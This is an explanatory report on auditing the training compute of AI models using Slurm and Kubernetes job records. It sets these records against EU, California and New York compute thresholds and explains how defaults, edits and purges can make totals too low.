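# Auditing cluster scheduler logs to reconstruct the compute used to train an AI model

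## What an auditor wants to know and why job records might tell it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use it to decide which models fall under their strictest rules, and regulators depend on the companies that build the models to report it. An auditor checking that figure would need evidence from the machines that did the work. One possible source is the scheduling software on a shared computing cluster, which logs who ran what, on which machines and for how long.

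The models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed architecture. In a training run, a program feeds data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Each addition or multiplication in the run is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. One Nvidia A100, a chip built for this arithmetic, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Real runs need more chip time because chips do not hold their rated speed for a whole run.

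Developers train AI models on clusters, which are groups of thousands of machines connected by a fast network. Most of the machines hold several accelerator chips, all called "GPUs" here. Many teams share one cluster, so researchers request machines by submitting a job, which consists of a command to run, the number of GPUs requested and the owner's name. A scheduler such as Slurm, or Kubernetes with a queueing add-on, holds the job in a queue, assigns machines to it when they become free and logs when it starts and ends. Operators keep these job records to share the machines fairly and to charge each team for its share. The natural unit for these records is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU allocated to a job for one hour, whether or not it was busy.

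Training a model can take hundreds of jobs. A single run usually takes several, because when a machine fails or a time limit expires, engineers start a new job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The main run (pre-training) is followed by rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and those jobs often have different owners.

### The legal thresholds

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 but kept this threshold, which appears in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission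 can change it by delegated act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as an indicative test for whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) listed that threshold as current in July 2026.

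California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's main one. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

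MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that both passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, and that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 as Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the law's two thresholds as 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore subject to the full European duties but to neither state's law.

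In all three places, developers calculate their own training compute. A provider that passes the European threshold, or expects to, has two weeks to notify the Commission, and according to PPC Land the notice must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California does not require developers to publish the figure. Its statute lists what a transparency report must contain, including the languages a model supports, but the list does not include compute.

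There are practical reasons to leave the count to the developer. A threshold can apply before a model is public, and only the developer knows which experiments, datasets and earlier checkpoints went into it. But a developer near the threshold has an interest in a low figure, and it alone holds the evidence. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The department's first review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027.

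### What counts as training compute

Two honest people can report different totals for the same cluster because they count different activities. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that no standardised method existed. There is still no European standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission has yet to request any for general-purpose models.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that developers fine-tune too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. The 1% figure is the weak part of the argument, since developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning since 2024. Neither the EU nor California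 adopted the recommendation.

The most detailed official rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). For the 10^25 test, providers should generally include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For the lower 10^23 test, they include only compute that directly updates the weights. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), worried that developers might game the rules, propose a broader count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. The first of their seven principles is to count everything technical that a developer spends on a project, including work that was not strictly necessary or did not lead directly to the final model. Two more make exceptions for open resources that others released free of charge and for work done only to reduce risks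 to society. The other four are to allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

The two schemes nearly agree on synthetic data, meaning training text or images that another model generated. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate any such data that is not publicly accessible, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Casper and colleagues also count the compute used to create datasets. The schemes differ on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission excludes the compute that trained the teacher, while Casper and colleagues include it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs under $6 million. That figure excluded the training of its teacher,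 R1, whose cost DeepSeek had not published when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The Commission and Casper and colleagues also treat evaluation differently. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, such as testing a model or probing it for harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues count the cycle of training, testing and retraining as part of development, and exempt a test only if its sole purpose is to reduce societal risk, as with tests for national-security dangers. The developer would have to justify each exemption in writing.

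Abandoned runs are the hardest case. Casper and colleagues count them, including when a developer trains several models and keeps the best. The Commission does not mention them by name, but it excludes compute that helped "only through lessons learnt by humans", which seems to cover a run that engineers stopped and never used again. If a later run started from the abandoned run's checkpoint, the earlier compute counts, because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any weights built into the model. If a developer trains five full models and releases the best one, all five should count by the reasoning about the 100 samples, but only one should count by the reasoning about lessons learnt. The guidelines do not settle which applies, so a developer just under the threshold could defend the smaller number.

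The example below, with an invented developer and amounts, shows how much this can matter. The last two columns apply the two sets of rules.

| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the released model | 7.0 | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Private synthetic data, with rejects | 1.5 | yes | yes |
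| Abandoned run, weights never reused | 2.0 | probably not | yes |
| Capability evaluations | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | 4.0 | no | yes |
| Tests for national-security risks only | 0.2 | no | no, if justified |
| Total counted | | 9.5 | 15.8 |

The same work falls just under the European threshold by the Commission's rules and well over it by the other set. Heim and Koessler think such details are not critical, since the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the gap in the table equals four to five months of growth. That hardly matters for a company far past 10^25, but for one approaching the threshold, it determines whether this model or the next is the first subject to the duties.

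The Commission also lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9.5 × 10^24 is therefore compatible with a true value of about 12 × 10^24, and an auditor who found that higher value would not have found a violation. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the annex does not require a separate figure for each activity. Casper and colleagues would require separate figures, in an auditable report with a reason for every estimate and exemption. An auditor with job records could check each line of such a report against particular jobs, but could check a single total only as a whole.

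### From job records to a figure

Outsiders already estimate training compute without access to a developer's machines. For most large language models, they multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. In the Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The method works well when a developer publishes both numbers, but badly otherwise. The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model training, had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 FLOP level and another 126 that might have passed it.

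Even with perfect inputs, that sum gives only the compute that one pass through the stated data should have taken. It leaves out the compute used for the rejected synthetic samples and for the abandoned run that supplied a starting checkpoint. Job records show what the machines were allocated to, and they are logged at the time, mostly for billing. The Commission also lets providers work from records like these, by tracking GPU use and converting it to operations. One of its examples converts 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s to about 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at half their peak rate. Because the two methods go wrong for different reasons, each is a check on the other. If the total from the job records is far below the estimate from model size and data, some jobs are probably missing.

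Heim and Koessler list external verifiability among the advantages of training compute as a measure, and suggest that the companies that supply the machines could verify it. Job records are the obvious evidence to use. The argument is that an auditor who obtains them, by law or by consent, can find the jobs that went into a model, work out how many operations each one performed, and add them up. This argument depends on five conditions.

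1. The records measure computation. A scheduler logs how long a job held its GPUs, and a GPU can sit idle or run at a third of its peak rate for all of that time.
2. An auditor can tie the records to the model. Otherwise the sum describes a cluster or a department, and the legal thresholds apply to models.
3. The labels are true. If a team files a training job as customer service or evaluation, an auditor who sorts by label will leave it out.
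4. Nobody has altered the records. The developer usually administers the database that holds them, and could shorten or delete an entry before an auditor sees it.
5. The records are complete. A genuine, unedited log is still no help with a job that ran on a rented cluster elsewhere, or on machines that the scheduler did not control.

Which of these conditions matters most depends on the counting rule. The Commission's rules count a job that generated private training data but not one that tested the model. Both jobs may consist of the same model producing text on the same GPUs, so the auditor relies heavily on the purpose label. The rules of Casper and colleagues count both jobs, so the auditor's main difficulty becomes meeting the second and fifth conditions, which require finding every abandoned branch and every teacher model. Some of these may be a year old and charged to another team.

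Not every finding needs all five. If the jobs an auditor can firmly tie to a model add up to more than 10^25 FLOP, the model exceeded that threshold even if some records are missing, because missing records could only raise the total. A finding that the model stayed under the threshold also requires complete records, and a developer just below a threshold will want an auditor to confirm that finding.

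## What Slurm records about a job

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that came out of scientific supercomputing. NVIDIA says that more than half of the top 100 systems in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking use it and that its users include developers of foundation models. The software is maintained by SchedMD, a company that Slurm's developers founded in 2010. NVIDIA bought SchedMD in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025), so the leading seller of AI chips now also maintains a program that logs their use. NVIDIA has promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral. An auditor can read the published code to see how Slurm fills in a field, although an AI developer can run a modified version on its own cluster.

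### From submission to database

Researchers usually submit a job to Slurm by running `sbatch` with the name of a script. The request goes to the controller, `slurmctld`, which manages the queue. Once the controller has allocated machines ("nodes") to the job, a Slurm program on each node starts the researcher's processes. The controller notifies the database daemon, `slurmdbd`, when the job starts and when it ends, and the daemon records both events in a MySQL or MariaDB database. Each job has one main entry there, plus an entry for each "step", a part of the job that the script launches separately.

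SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* recommends the separate daemon partly for security, since users' commands would otherwise need the database password. One daemon can also collect records from several clusters, which saves an auditor some work. But operators have to set this up. Slurm keeps no accounting records if they leave `AccountingStorageType` empty, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for the main configuration file.

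### The fields an auditor needs

Operators and users read the records with the `sacct` command. Its manual, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists about 120 fields. The table shows the ones an auditor needs most, with values from an invented training job.

| Field | What it holds | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Login name | Slurm, from the submitter's login | mlee |
| Account | Project or group to charge | Submitter, or a default | lm-core |
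| WCKey | Free-text tag that can cut across accounts | Submitter, or a default | atlas2 |
| JobName | Name of the job | Submitter | atlas2_main |
| AllocTRES | Amount of each resource allocated | Controller | node=512, gres/gpu=4096 |
| NodeList | Names of the nodes | Controller | gpu[0001-0512] |
| Start | Time the job began running | Controller | 4 March 2026, 02:10 |
| End | Time it stopped | Controller | 4 March 2026, 08:10 |
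| Elapsed | Running time | Slurm, from the times above | 06:00:00 |
| WorkDir | Directory where the job runs its commands | Submitter | /work/atlas2 |
| SubmitLine | Full command that submitted the job | Slurm, copying the submitter's command | sbatch -A lm-core -N 512 --gres=gpu:8 train.sh |
| StdOut | File-name pattern for printed output | Submitter | /work/atlas2/logs/%j.out |
| Comment | Free text | Submitter | (blank) |
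| Restarts | Number of times the job went back into the queue or restarted | Controller | 2 |
| SLUID | Identifier unique to one run of the job | Slurm | s8GQ2M7R4XTB00 |

The controller fills in the fields that measure machine time, so a researcher cannot make a job look shorter by mislabelling it, but the submitter supplies most of the fields that indicate what the job was for. The User field is the most reliable evidence of who was responsible, because Slurm takes it from the login. If a team launches all its training from one shared login, though, the field identifies only the team.

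The GPU-hours follow from the table. The job held 512 nodes with 8 GPUs each for 6 hours:

512 × 8 × 6 = 24,576 GPU-hours

AllocTRES records the product of the first two numbers, 4,096 GPUs. An auditor who knows from an inventory that these nodes have eight GPUs each can check this total by multiplying the number of nodes in NodeList by eight.

### Requeued jobs and the default query

The example job has a Restarts value of 2. Twice before, a node failed and Slurm put the job back in the queue under the same job number. Slurm keeps a separate record for each run:

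| Run | Start | How it ended | Elapsed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 06:00 | Node failure | 30 hours | 122,880 |
| 2 | 3 March, 12:50 | Node failure | 12 hours | 49,152 |
| 3 | 4 March, 02:10 | Completed | 6 hours | 24,576 |
| Total | | | 48 hours | 196,608 |

When several records share a job number, `sacct` shows only the most recent one by default. An auditor who looks up this job with the default settings sees only the third run and counts 24,576 GPU-hours, an eighth of the true total. The `--duplicates` (or `-D`) option also shows the other two runs. Without it, the submission time doesn't reveal that runs are missing, because Slurm resets it at each requeue. The only sign is the Restarts field, which `sacct` prints only on request.

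This can happen without bad faith, and the error always makes the total too low. It is most likely on the largest jobs, which have the most nodes that can fail. Slurm 25.11, released in November 2025, added an "expedited requeue" for very large jobs on unstable nodes (Jacobsen, 2026, *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*). Operators have to enable it, and each job has to opt in. Instead of requeueing a job, engineers can submit a new one from the last checkpoint. Each run then has its own job number and appears in the default output, but the auditor has to recognise that the runs belong together.

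Adding `--duplicates` can return records of unrelated jobs, because job numbers start again after 67,043,328 and a busy cluster may reuse one. In newer records, the SLUID, which Jacobsen lists among the additions in 25.11, distinguishes these jobs because it changes with each run and Slurm never reuses it. OriginalSLUID also changes at a requeue, so it doesn't link the three runs above. It links only the records of a job that changed size while running. For jobs that ran under older versions, an auditor has to separate reused numbers by submission time, user and job name.

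Several other defaults of `sacct` also narrow the results. Without options, it covers only the local cluster and only the time since midnight, and it shows ordinary users only their own jobs. It also prints the steps on separate lines below each job, so adding up every line counts some of the time twice. A query for an audit would look more like this, run by an administrator:

`sacct --allusers --allclusters --allocations --duplicates --truncate --starttime=2026-03-01 --endtime=2026-04-01`

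The option `--allocations` leaves out the steps. A query that would return more than 3 GB fails, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the database daemon's configuration, so an auditor will probably have to work month by month. A job that runs across the end of a month then appears at full length in both months unless the auditor adds `--truncate`, which cuts each job's times to the period of the query. An auditor who receives a spreadsheet instead of database access should ask for the exact command that produced it.

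### What Slurm keeps only if configured

Slurm does not record GPU counts by default. The setting `AccountingStorageTRES` determines which resources it tracks, and SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* lists the defaults as billing, CPUs, energy, memory, nodes, local disk, memory pages and virtual memory. An operator has to add `gres/gpu` to track GPUs. Operators sometimes overlook this. In *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, Ole (2021) asked SchedMD why GPU counts were missing from finished jobs and was told to configure `AccountingStorageTRES`.

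An auditor can often recover a missing GPU count. If a job had its nodes to itself, as large training jobs normally do, the count is the number of nodes times the GPUs per node. The Exclusive field shows whether it did. SubmitLine may also contain the GPU request, as in the example. For small jobs that shared a node, the auditor has to rely on SubmitLine or a stored script.

If a cluster has more than one type of GPU, the auditor also needs to know which type each job used, because an hour on a newer chip can represent several times as much computation as an hour on an older one. Operators can track types separately, for example as "tesla" and "volta". SchedMD's pages disagree about what happens when an operator tracks GPUs only by type and a user requests them without naming a type. *Trackable RESources* and *Resource Limits* both warn that Slurm will not count the GPUs. According to the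 *slurm.conf* manual, Slurm counts them under one of the types, possibly the wrong one. The auditor can identify the type from NodeList if they have an inventory of which chips were in which nodes at the time.

Adding `gres/gpu` also makes Slurm track GPU activity and GPU memory, but a separate plug-in has to collect the measurements from the nodes, and an operator can turn collection off. Slurm stores these measurements in the step entries, so the query above, which leaves out steps, would show them as zero.

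Slurm's default list of tracked resources includes energy, but Slurm collects no energy readings unless operators configure a way to measure it. The readings cover a whole node, so they represent one job's consumption only if that job had the node to itself.

#### Scripts and the missing checkpoint field

Slurm stores a job's script, environment variables and Comment only if an operator turns on an option for each. Another option stops Slurm from storing the StdOut path. The script is probably the most informative record an auditor could get of a job, because it contains the commands the job ran. *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table* (Ole, 2025) relays reports from sites that stored scripts can make a database upgrade take many hours, which gives operators a reason not to keep them. Some jobs have no script, including those that reach Slurm from Kubernetes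 through a connector named Slurm Bridge.

No Slurm field holds the path of a checkpoint. The training program loads and saves checkpoints itself, and Slurm takes no part in it. The path may still appear indirectly:

- The stored script or the environment variables may contain it, for instance as an instruction to load `/ckpt/atlas2/step_84000`.
- SubmitLine contains it if the researcher typed it after the script's name.
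- WorkDir may be the directory, or near the directory, where the job saved its checkpoints.
- StdOut leads to the job's printed output, where training programs commonly report each checkpoint they load or save. Slurm stores only the file's location, as a pattern in which `%j` stands for the job number. The researcher can delete the file.
- Comment may contain it if the developer's own tools write it there.

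Many scripts only name a configuration file, which names the checkpoint. The auditor then needs that file as it was on the day of the job, but Slurm does not keep a copy. Newer versions of Slurm can attach a structured document named KV, of up to 1 MiB, to each job. It would be a good place for developers to record a checkpoint's path and digital fingerprint.

### Accounts and associations

An account in Slurm is a group to charge for machine time, and accounts can form a tree. DTU's *Slurm accounting*, an administrators' guide from the Technical University of Denmark, gives the example of a university account with the physics department below it, a research section below the department, and the section's students below that. An AI developer could similarly organize its accounts by research area and model.

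An association is a combination of a cluster, an account, a user and, optionally, a partition (a named group of nodes). Operators create one for each account that a user may charge, and can attach limits to it. Slurm checks a job's Account field against these associations only if the operator sets `AccountingStorageEnforce`, which is unset by default. DTU says that accounts and users have no effect until the operator turns enforcement on. Without enforcement, the researcher in the example could charge the training job to a customer-service account without belonging to it.

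With the value `associations`, Slurm checks only that users belong to the account they name, and refuses the job if they don't. A researcher who belongs to both a training account and an evaluation account can therefore submit a training run under either. The choice can affect the compute total, because the European Commission's counting rules include training and exclude diagnostic evaluation. Slurm also fills in the user's default account when a submission names none, so some jobs are mislabeled because the user didn't specify an account. The section "Whether project and purpose labels are true" covers other reasons for choosing a wrong account.

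WCKey is weaker still. Slurm tracks it only if the operator turns tracking on, and users can type any string unless the operator also adds a value to the enforcement setting that restricts them to approved keys. It can still help an auditor, because several teams usually work on a model and a WCKey can group their jobs across accounts.

### Who can change a record after the job ends

Administrators edit the database with the `sacctmgr` command. Its manual, SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, describes the fields that people can change after a job ends. Users can edit two free-text fields on their own jobs, Comment and Extra, as well as the derived exit code, which marks whether the job succeeded. SchedMD lets users change that code based on their own judgement of the result, so an auditor should not assume that a "failed" job contributed nothing to a model. The job's owner, an operator or an administrator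 can replace the KV document. Only administrators can change AdminComment, a free-text field, and SystemComment, which a plug-in usually fills in. The manual also describes how to rename a job's WCKey but doesn't specify who may do it.

The same command can change a finished job's resource counts, including the number of GPUs. SchedMD warns, "This is permanent, the original value will be lost afterwards." The manual does not specify who may make this change either. If someone changed the GPU count of the last run in the example from 4,096 to 512, its calculated compute would fall from 24,576 GPU-hours to 3,072.

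The manual is inconsistent about which fields can be edited after a job completes. A few lines after the warning, it lists only seven fields as editable: AdminComment, Comment, DerivedExitCode, Extra, KV, SystemComment and WCKey. An earlier summary in the same manual also includes resource counts. An auditor who read only the list of seven would wrongly conclude that nobody could edit the resource count, the most important number in the record.

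Neither list includes NodeList, SubmitLine, Start or End. The auditor can therefore multiply the nodes in NodeList by the GPUs per node and compare the result with AllocTRES for every large job. In the altered example, this would give 4,096 GPUs, against the 512 recorded. But these limits apply only to people who use `sacctmgr`. Anyone with the database password can change any field directly in SQL, and administrators sometimes do. Senator (2023), in *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed*, told SchedMD that the site had used direct SQL "hacks", at the suggestion of SchedMD's staff, to deal with growing tables. The section "Whether the records have been altered" covers cryptographic protection against such edits.

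Slurm keeps a list of transactions that shows who made each change to clusters, accounts, associations "etc." and when. It is unclear whether "etc." includes edits to job records. An auditor could find out by having an operator change the GPU count of a dummy job and then checking whether the change appears in the list. Operators can also delete old transactions.

Some clusters keep second copies of the job data, which someone altering the main database might miss. A completion plug-in can write each job's name, user, nodes, start, end and exit status to a text file or a separate database. This duplication helps an auditor, although SchedMD describes the plug-in as probably redundant on a cluster that already has accounting. Another plug-in can record every submission, with its options and environment variables, in the system log. Since version 25.11, Slurm can also send job details to Kafka,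 a message-streaming system, when a job starts and when it ends. These features are all optional, so an auditor has to ask which ones the operator was running at the time.

### Deleted and missing records

Slurm never deletes job records unless an operator sets a limit, `PurgeJobAfter`, to keep the database manageable. With a limit of 12 months, Slurm deletes records at the start of each month for jobs that ended more than 12 months earlier, so records of jobs that ended in March 2026 would be deleted at the start of April 2027. An audit could easily come later than that, for instance if a new model started from one of the old checkpoints.

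Slurm can archive the records as it deletes them, but does not by default. If an operator turns archiving on without choosing a directory, the files go to `/tmp`, which many Linux systems empty when they restart. An operator can load surviving archive files into a second database for the auditor to search. Even without an archive, Slurm keeps usage totals for each cluster, association and WCKey, unless the operator purges those as well. The totals would show how much machine time the lm-core account used in March, which is an upper limit on the work the developer could have charged to it that month. They do not list individual jobs.

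Scripts may be deleted much sooner than job records. At Senator's site, administrators needed to keep the job history indefinitely but the scripts and environments for only two to eight weeks, while support staff might look at them. Slurm could not delete scripts and environments separately from the job history at the time, but it has been able to since version 26.05, as Nielsen told other administrators on SchedMD's mailing list. An auditor may therefore find years of job records without scripts even if nobody was hiding anything.

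If `AccountingStorageEnforce` includes `nojobs`, Slurm stores no job information in the database but still enforces limits on users. SchedMD suggests this setting for sites that want limits but are not interested in utilisation. The value `all` does not include `nojobs`, so an operator has to set it by name. Auditors should ask for every version of `slurm.conf` from the period in question, because the current file does not show whether `nojobs` was set earlier.

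Failures cause smaller gaps. If the database daemon stops responding, the controller queues its messages and delivers them later. In a long outage the queue can fill up, and the controller then starts to drop messages. Operators of busy clusters can set the daemon to save its data in batches, about a second apart. A crash can then destroy the unsaved batch, though SchedMD considers that risk very low.

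A lost end message creates what Slurm calls a runaway job, which has finished but still appears in the database as running. Operators can repair such records with `sacctmgr`, which sets the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times, normally the start time, and by default marks the job as completed. If this happened to the last run in the example, its record would still list 512 nodes and 4,096 GPUs, but the elapsed time would be zero and the 24,576 GPU-hours would be missing from any total. An auditor can search for completed jobs with many nodes and no running time, and look for the real end time in the completion log or the job's printed output.

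## What Kubernetes and companies' own job trackers record

Google released Kubernetes in 2014 as open-source software for running web services, which stay up indefinitely and answer requests. AI developers later adopted it for training, and by 2021 OpenAI ran a Kubernetes cluster of 7,500 machines. The operator of a web service mostly needs to know whether the right programs are running now, so Kubernetes stores the desired and current state of the cluster. It has no equivalent of Slurm's accounting database, and it keeps its description of a finished job only until a person or a clean-up program deletes it.

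### Objects and the people behind them

Kubernetes represents everything on a cluster as an "object", which its documentation defines as a "record of intent". Most objects have a spec, which the user writes, and a status, which Kubernetes fills in. A researcher's spec might ask for 512 copies of a training program with eight GPUs each. Kubernetes starts the copies, replaces any that fail, and overwrites the status as things change. By default, the API server, which handles all requests to the cluster, has the underlying database discard old versions of objects every five minutes, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* documentation. But many operators back up this database, and each backup lists the jobs that existed at the time. A year of nightly backups would give an auditor a rough history of the longest jobs.

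The copies of the program run in pods, each made up of one or more containers (packaged programs) that run together on one node. A large training job normally has one pod per node. The Kubernetes object called a Job creates the pods and replaces those that fail. Each pod requests GPUs with a line such as `nvidia.com/gpu: 8`, which gives their number but not their type. If the spec also restricts the pod to nodes with a label such as `accelerator: nvidia-tesla-p100`, the auditor can identify the chip from the label. Otherwise the auditor has to look up the node in an inventory. Node names can mislead, because Kubernetes can treat a replacement machine as the old one if the operator reuses its name.

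None of these fields identifies the researcher. Kubernetes has no objects for human users because an outside service manages their accounts (Kubernetes' *Authenticating*). A pod's record does include a service account, which is an identity for programs, but pods in the same namespace share a default one unless their specs set another.

The project is easier to find because operators commonly give each team its own namespace, a named division of the cluster, and restrict who can create jobs there. With those restrictions, a namespace is about as good evidence of the project as a Slurm account with enforcement turned on. Labels, which are pairs such as `project: atlas2`, are weaker evidence because users can add or change them at any time and decide what they mean. Job names are also unreliable, since a new job can take the name of a deleted one. The safest identifier for a job is its UID,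 which Kubernetes generates for each object and never reuses on the same cluster.

### How long the objects last

Kubernetes also produces short reports called events, for instance when it assigns a pod to a node or a container fails to start. They would make a useful timeline, but the API server keeps them for only one hour by default. The bug report *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4* gives a default of three hours for OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes. Even a recent list may have gaps, as Kubernetes' *Events* describes events as "informative, best-effort, supplemental data".

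Finished Jobs can last much longer. Kubernetes deletes one automatically only if its spec sets a time limit, `ttlSecondsAfterFinished`. The researcher can set this limit, or an administrator's program can add it to every Job on the cluster, as Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* explains. The program can also set different limits for Jobs with different labels, so one project's Jobs may last for months and another's for minutes. When Kubernetes deletes a Job, it also deletes the Job's pods.

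Operators have good reason to delete old objects, which take up space in the cluster's database. Kubernetes' *KEP-592*, the design document for the time limit, lists Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, among the systems that needed it. The UK's Ministry of Justice recommends the time limit to users of its platform, saying finished Jobs "are usually no longer needed".

Pods can also disappear before their Job does. Kubernetes starts deleting finished pods once a cluster has more than 12,500 of them, the default given in Tenable's *1.3.1 Ensure that the --terminated-pod-gc-threshold argument is set as appropriate*. Running a 512-pod training job 25 times would exceed that limit. The Job would still show how many pods it specified, but the record of which nodes they ran on would be gone.

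### The API audit log

The API server can log each request it receives, including who sent it. This audit log is the only part of standard Kubernetes that links a job to a person, and it is off by default. To turn it on, an operator must supply a policy file and a destination for the log. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four levels of detail, and the policy can set a different level for each type of object.

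| Level | What Kubernetes logs | What an auditor learns about a new training job |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | User, time, action and object | mlee created the Job atlas2-main in namespace lm-core at 05:40 |
| Request | The above and the content of the request | It asked for 512 pods with eight GPUs each; also its container image, command and labels |
| RequestResponse | The above and the server's reply | The Job's UID, and any values that Kubernetes or an add-on filled in or changed |

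To see GPU requests, an auditor needs at least the Request level for Jobs or for pods. The sample policy in the documentation logs changes to pods at the RequestResponse level, but it logs Jobs only at the Metadata level because they belong to a group of objects that the policy does not mention. The log would therefore show that mlee created a Job, but not how many GPUs it requested. The entries for the pods would include the GPU requests, but they would list Kubernetes' Job controller as the user, because it creates the pods. An auditor would have to match the pod entries to the Job entries, using the reference to the Job that each pod contains.

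In-house launchers create a similar problem. If researchers start jobs through a company web page, the audit log may record every job under the launcher's service account, so the auditor also needs the launcher's own log.

Later changes to a Job can be hard to interpret in logs recorded at the Request level. When a user changes one field, such as the number of parallel pods, the log may contain only that change, and the auditor has to reconstruct the whole Job from earlier entries. The RequestResponse level avoids this by including the resulting object.

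The operator's storage settings limit how far back the log goes. The example configuration in Mirantis' *kube-apiserver*, for a commercial version of Kubernetes, leaves auditing off. If an operator turns it on, the example settings keep ten old files of 10 MB each, for at most 30 days. Kubernetes' documentation gives 200 audit events per second as an example of a cluster's load. If each event took 1 kB, such a cluster would fill all ten files and the current one in about nine minutes, so old entries would be deleted long before the 30-day limit.

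Operators who need a longer history usually send the log to another system. By default, Kubernetes then buffers the events and drops some if they arrive too fast. The API server counts the events it fails to export, so an auditor should ask for that count, `apiserver_audit_error_total`, along with the log. The `blocking-strict` setting is safer because the API server then rejects any request whose arrival it can't log.

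### Add-ons that keep a history

#### Queueing systems

Operators often add a queueing system to Kubernetes because it was not built to share GPUs among competing teams. One of the most common is Kueue, which holds each Job until its team's quota has room. The Kueue documentation page *Workload* describes the object that Kueue creates for each Job, which records the namespace, the queue, the number of pods and the resources each pod requests. The object also counts the Job's evictions by reason, but these counts are not dated.

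Kueue doesn't copy a Job's labels to the Workload by default, but operators can list labels or annotations to copy, such as a billing code. Kueue copies them when it creates the Workload and doesn't update them afterwards, so an auditor can still find the original value there if someone later changes the Job's label. If an operator has turned on concurrent admission, one Job can have a parent Workload and several variants, and an auditor who added up all of them would count the job more than once.

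Kueue keeps Workloads indefinitely by default, according to its *Setup garbage-collection of workload*. But a Job owns its Workload, and Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that Kubernetes deletes an object's dependents along with it by default. A time limit on keeping Jobs therefore usually removes their Workloads too. Volcano, another queueing system, also keeps finished jobs until someone deletes them or sets a limit.

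#### GPU readings

Metrics exporters measure the machines at regular intervals and pass the readings to a storage program, usually Prometheus. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* takes readings from each GPU every 30 seconds by default, including its power draw and how busy its arithmetic units are. Each reading includes the GPU's unique identifier and can include the machine's name. If operators turn the option on, the exporter also adds the name of the pod that holds the GPU, which it gets from the Kubernetes program on that node. Without pod names, an auditor can still assign the readings to a job if other records show which nodes the job ran on and when.

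AMD's exporter can attach labels for the pod and namespace and, on Slurm clusters, for the job number and user. AMD's *Slurm integration* notes that the Slurm labels are off by default.

Prometheus deletes readings after 15 days unless the operator chooses another limit. Operators hesitate to extend it because of the volume of data. A job with 4,096 GPUs produces about 20 million readings of a single quantity in 42 hours.

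#### Cost-allocation tools

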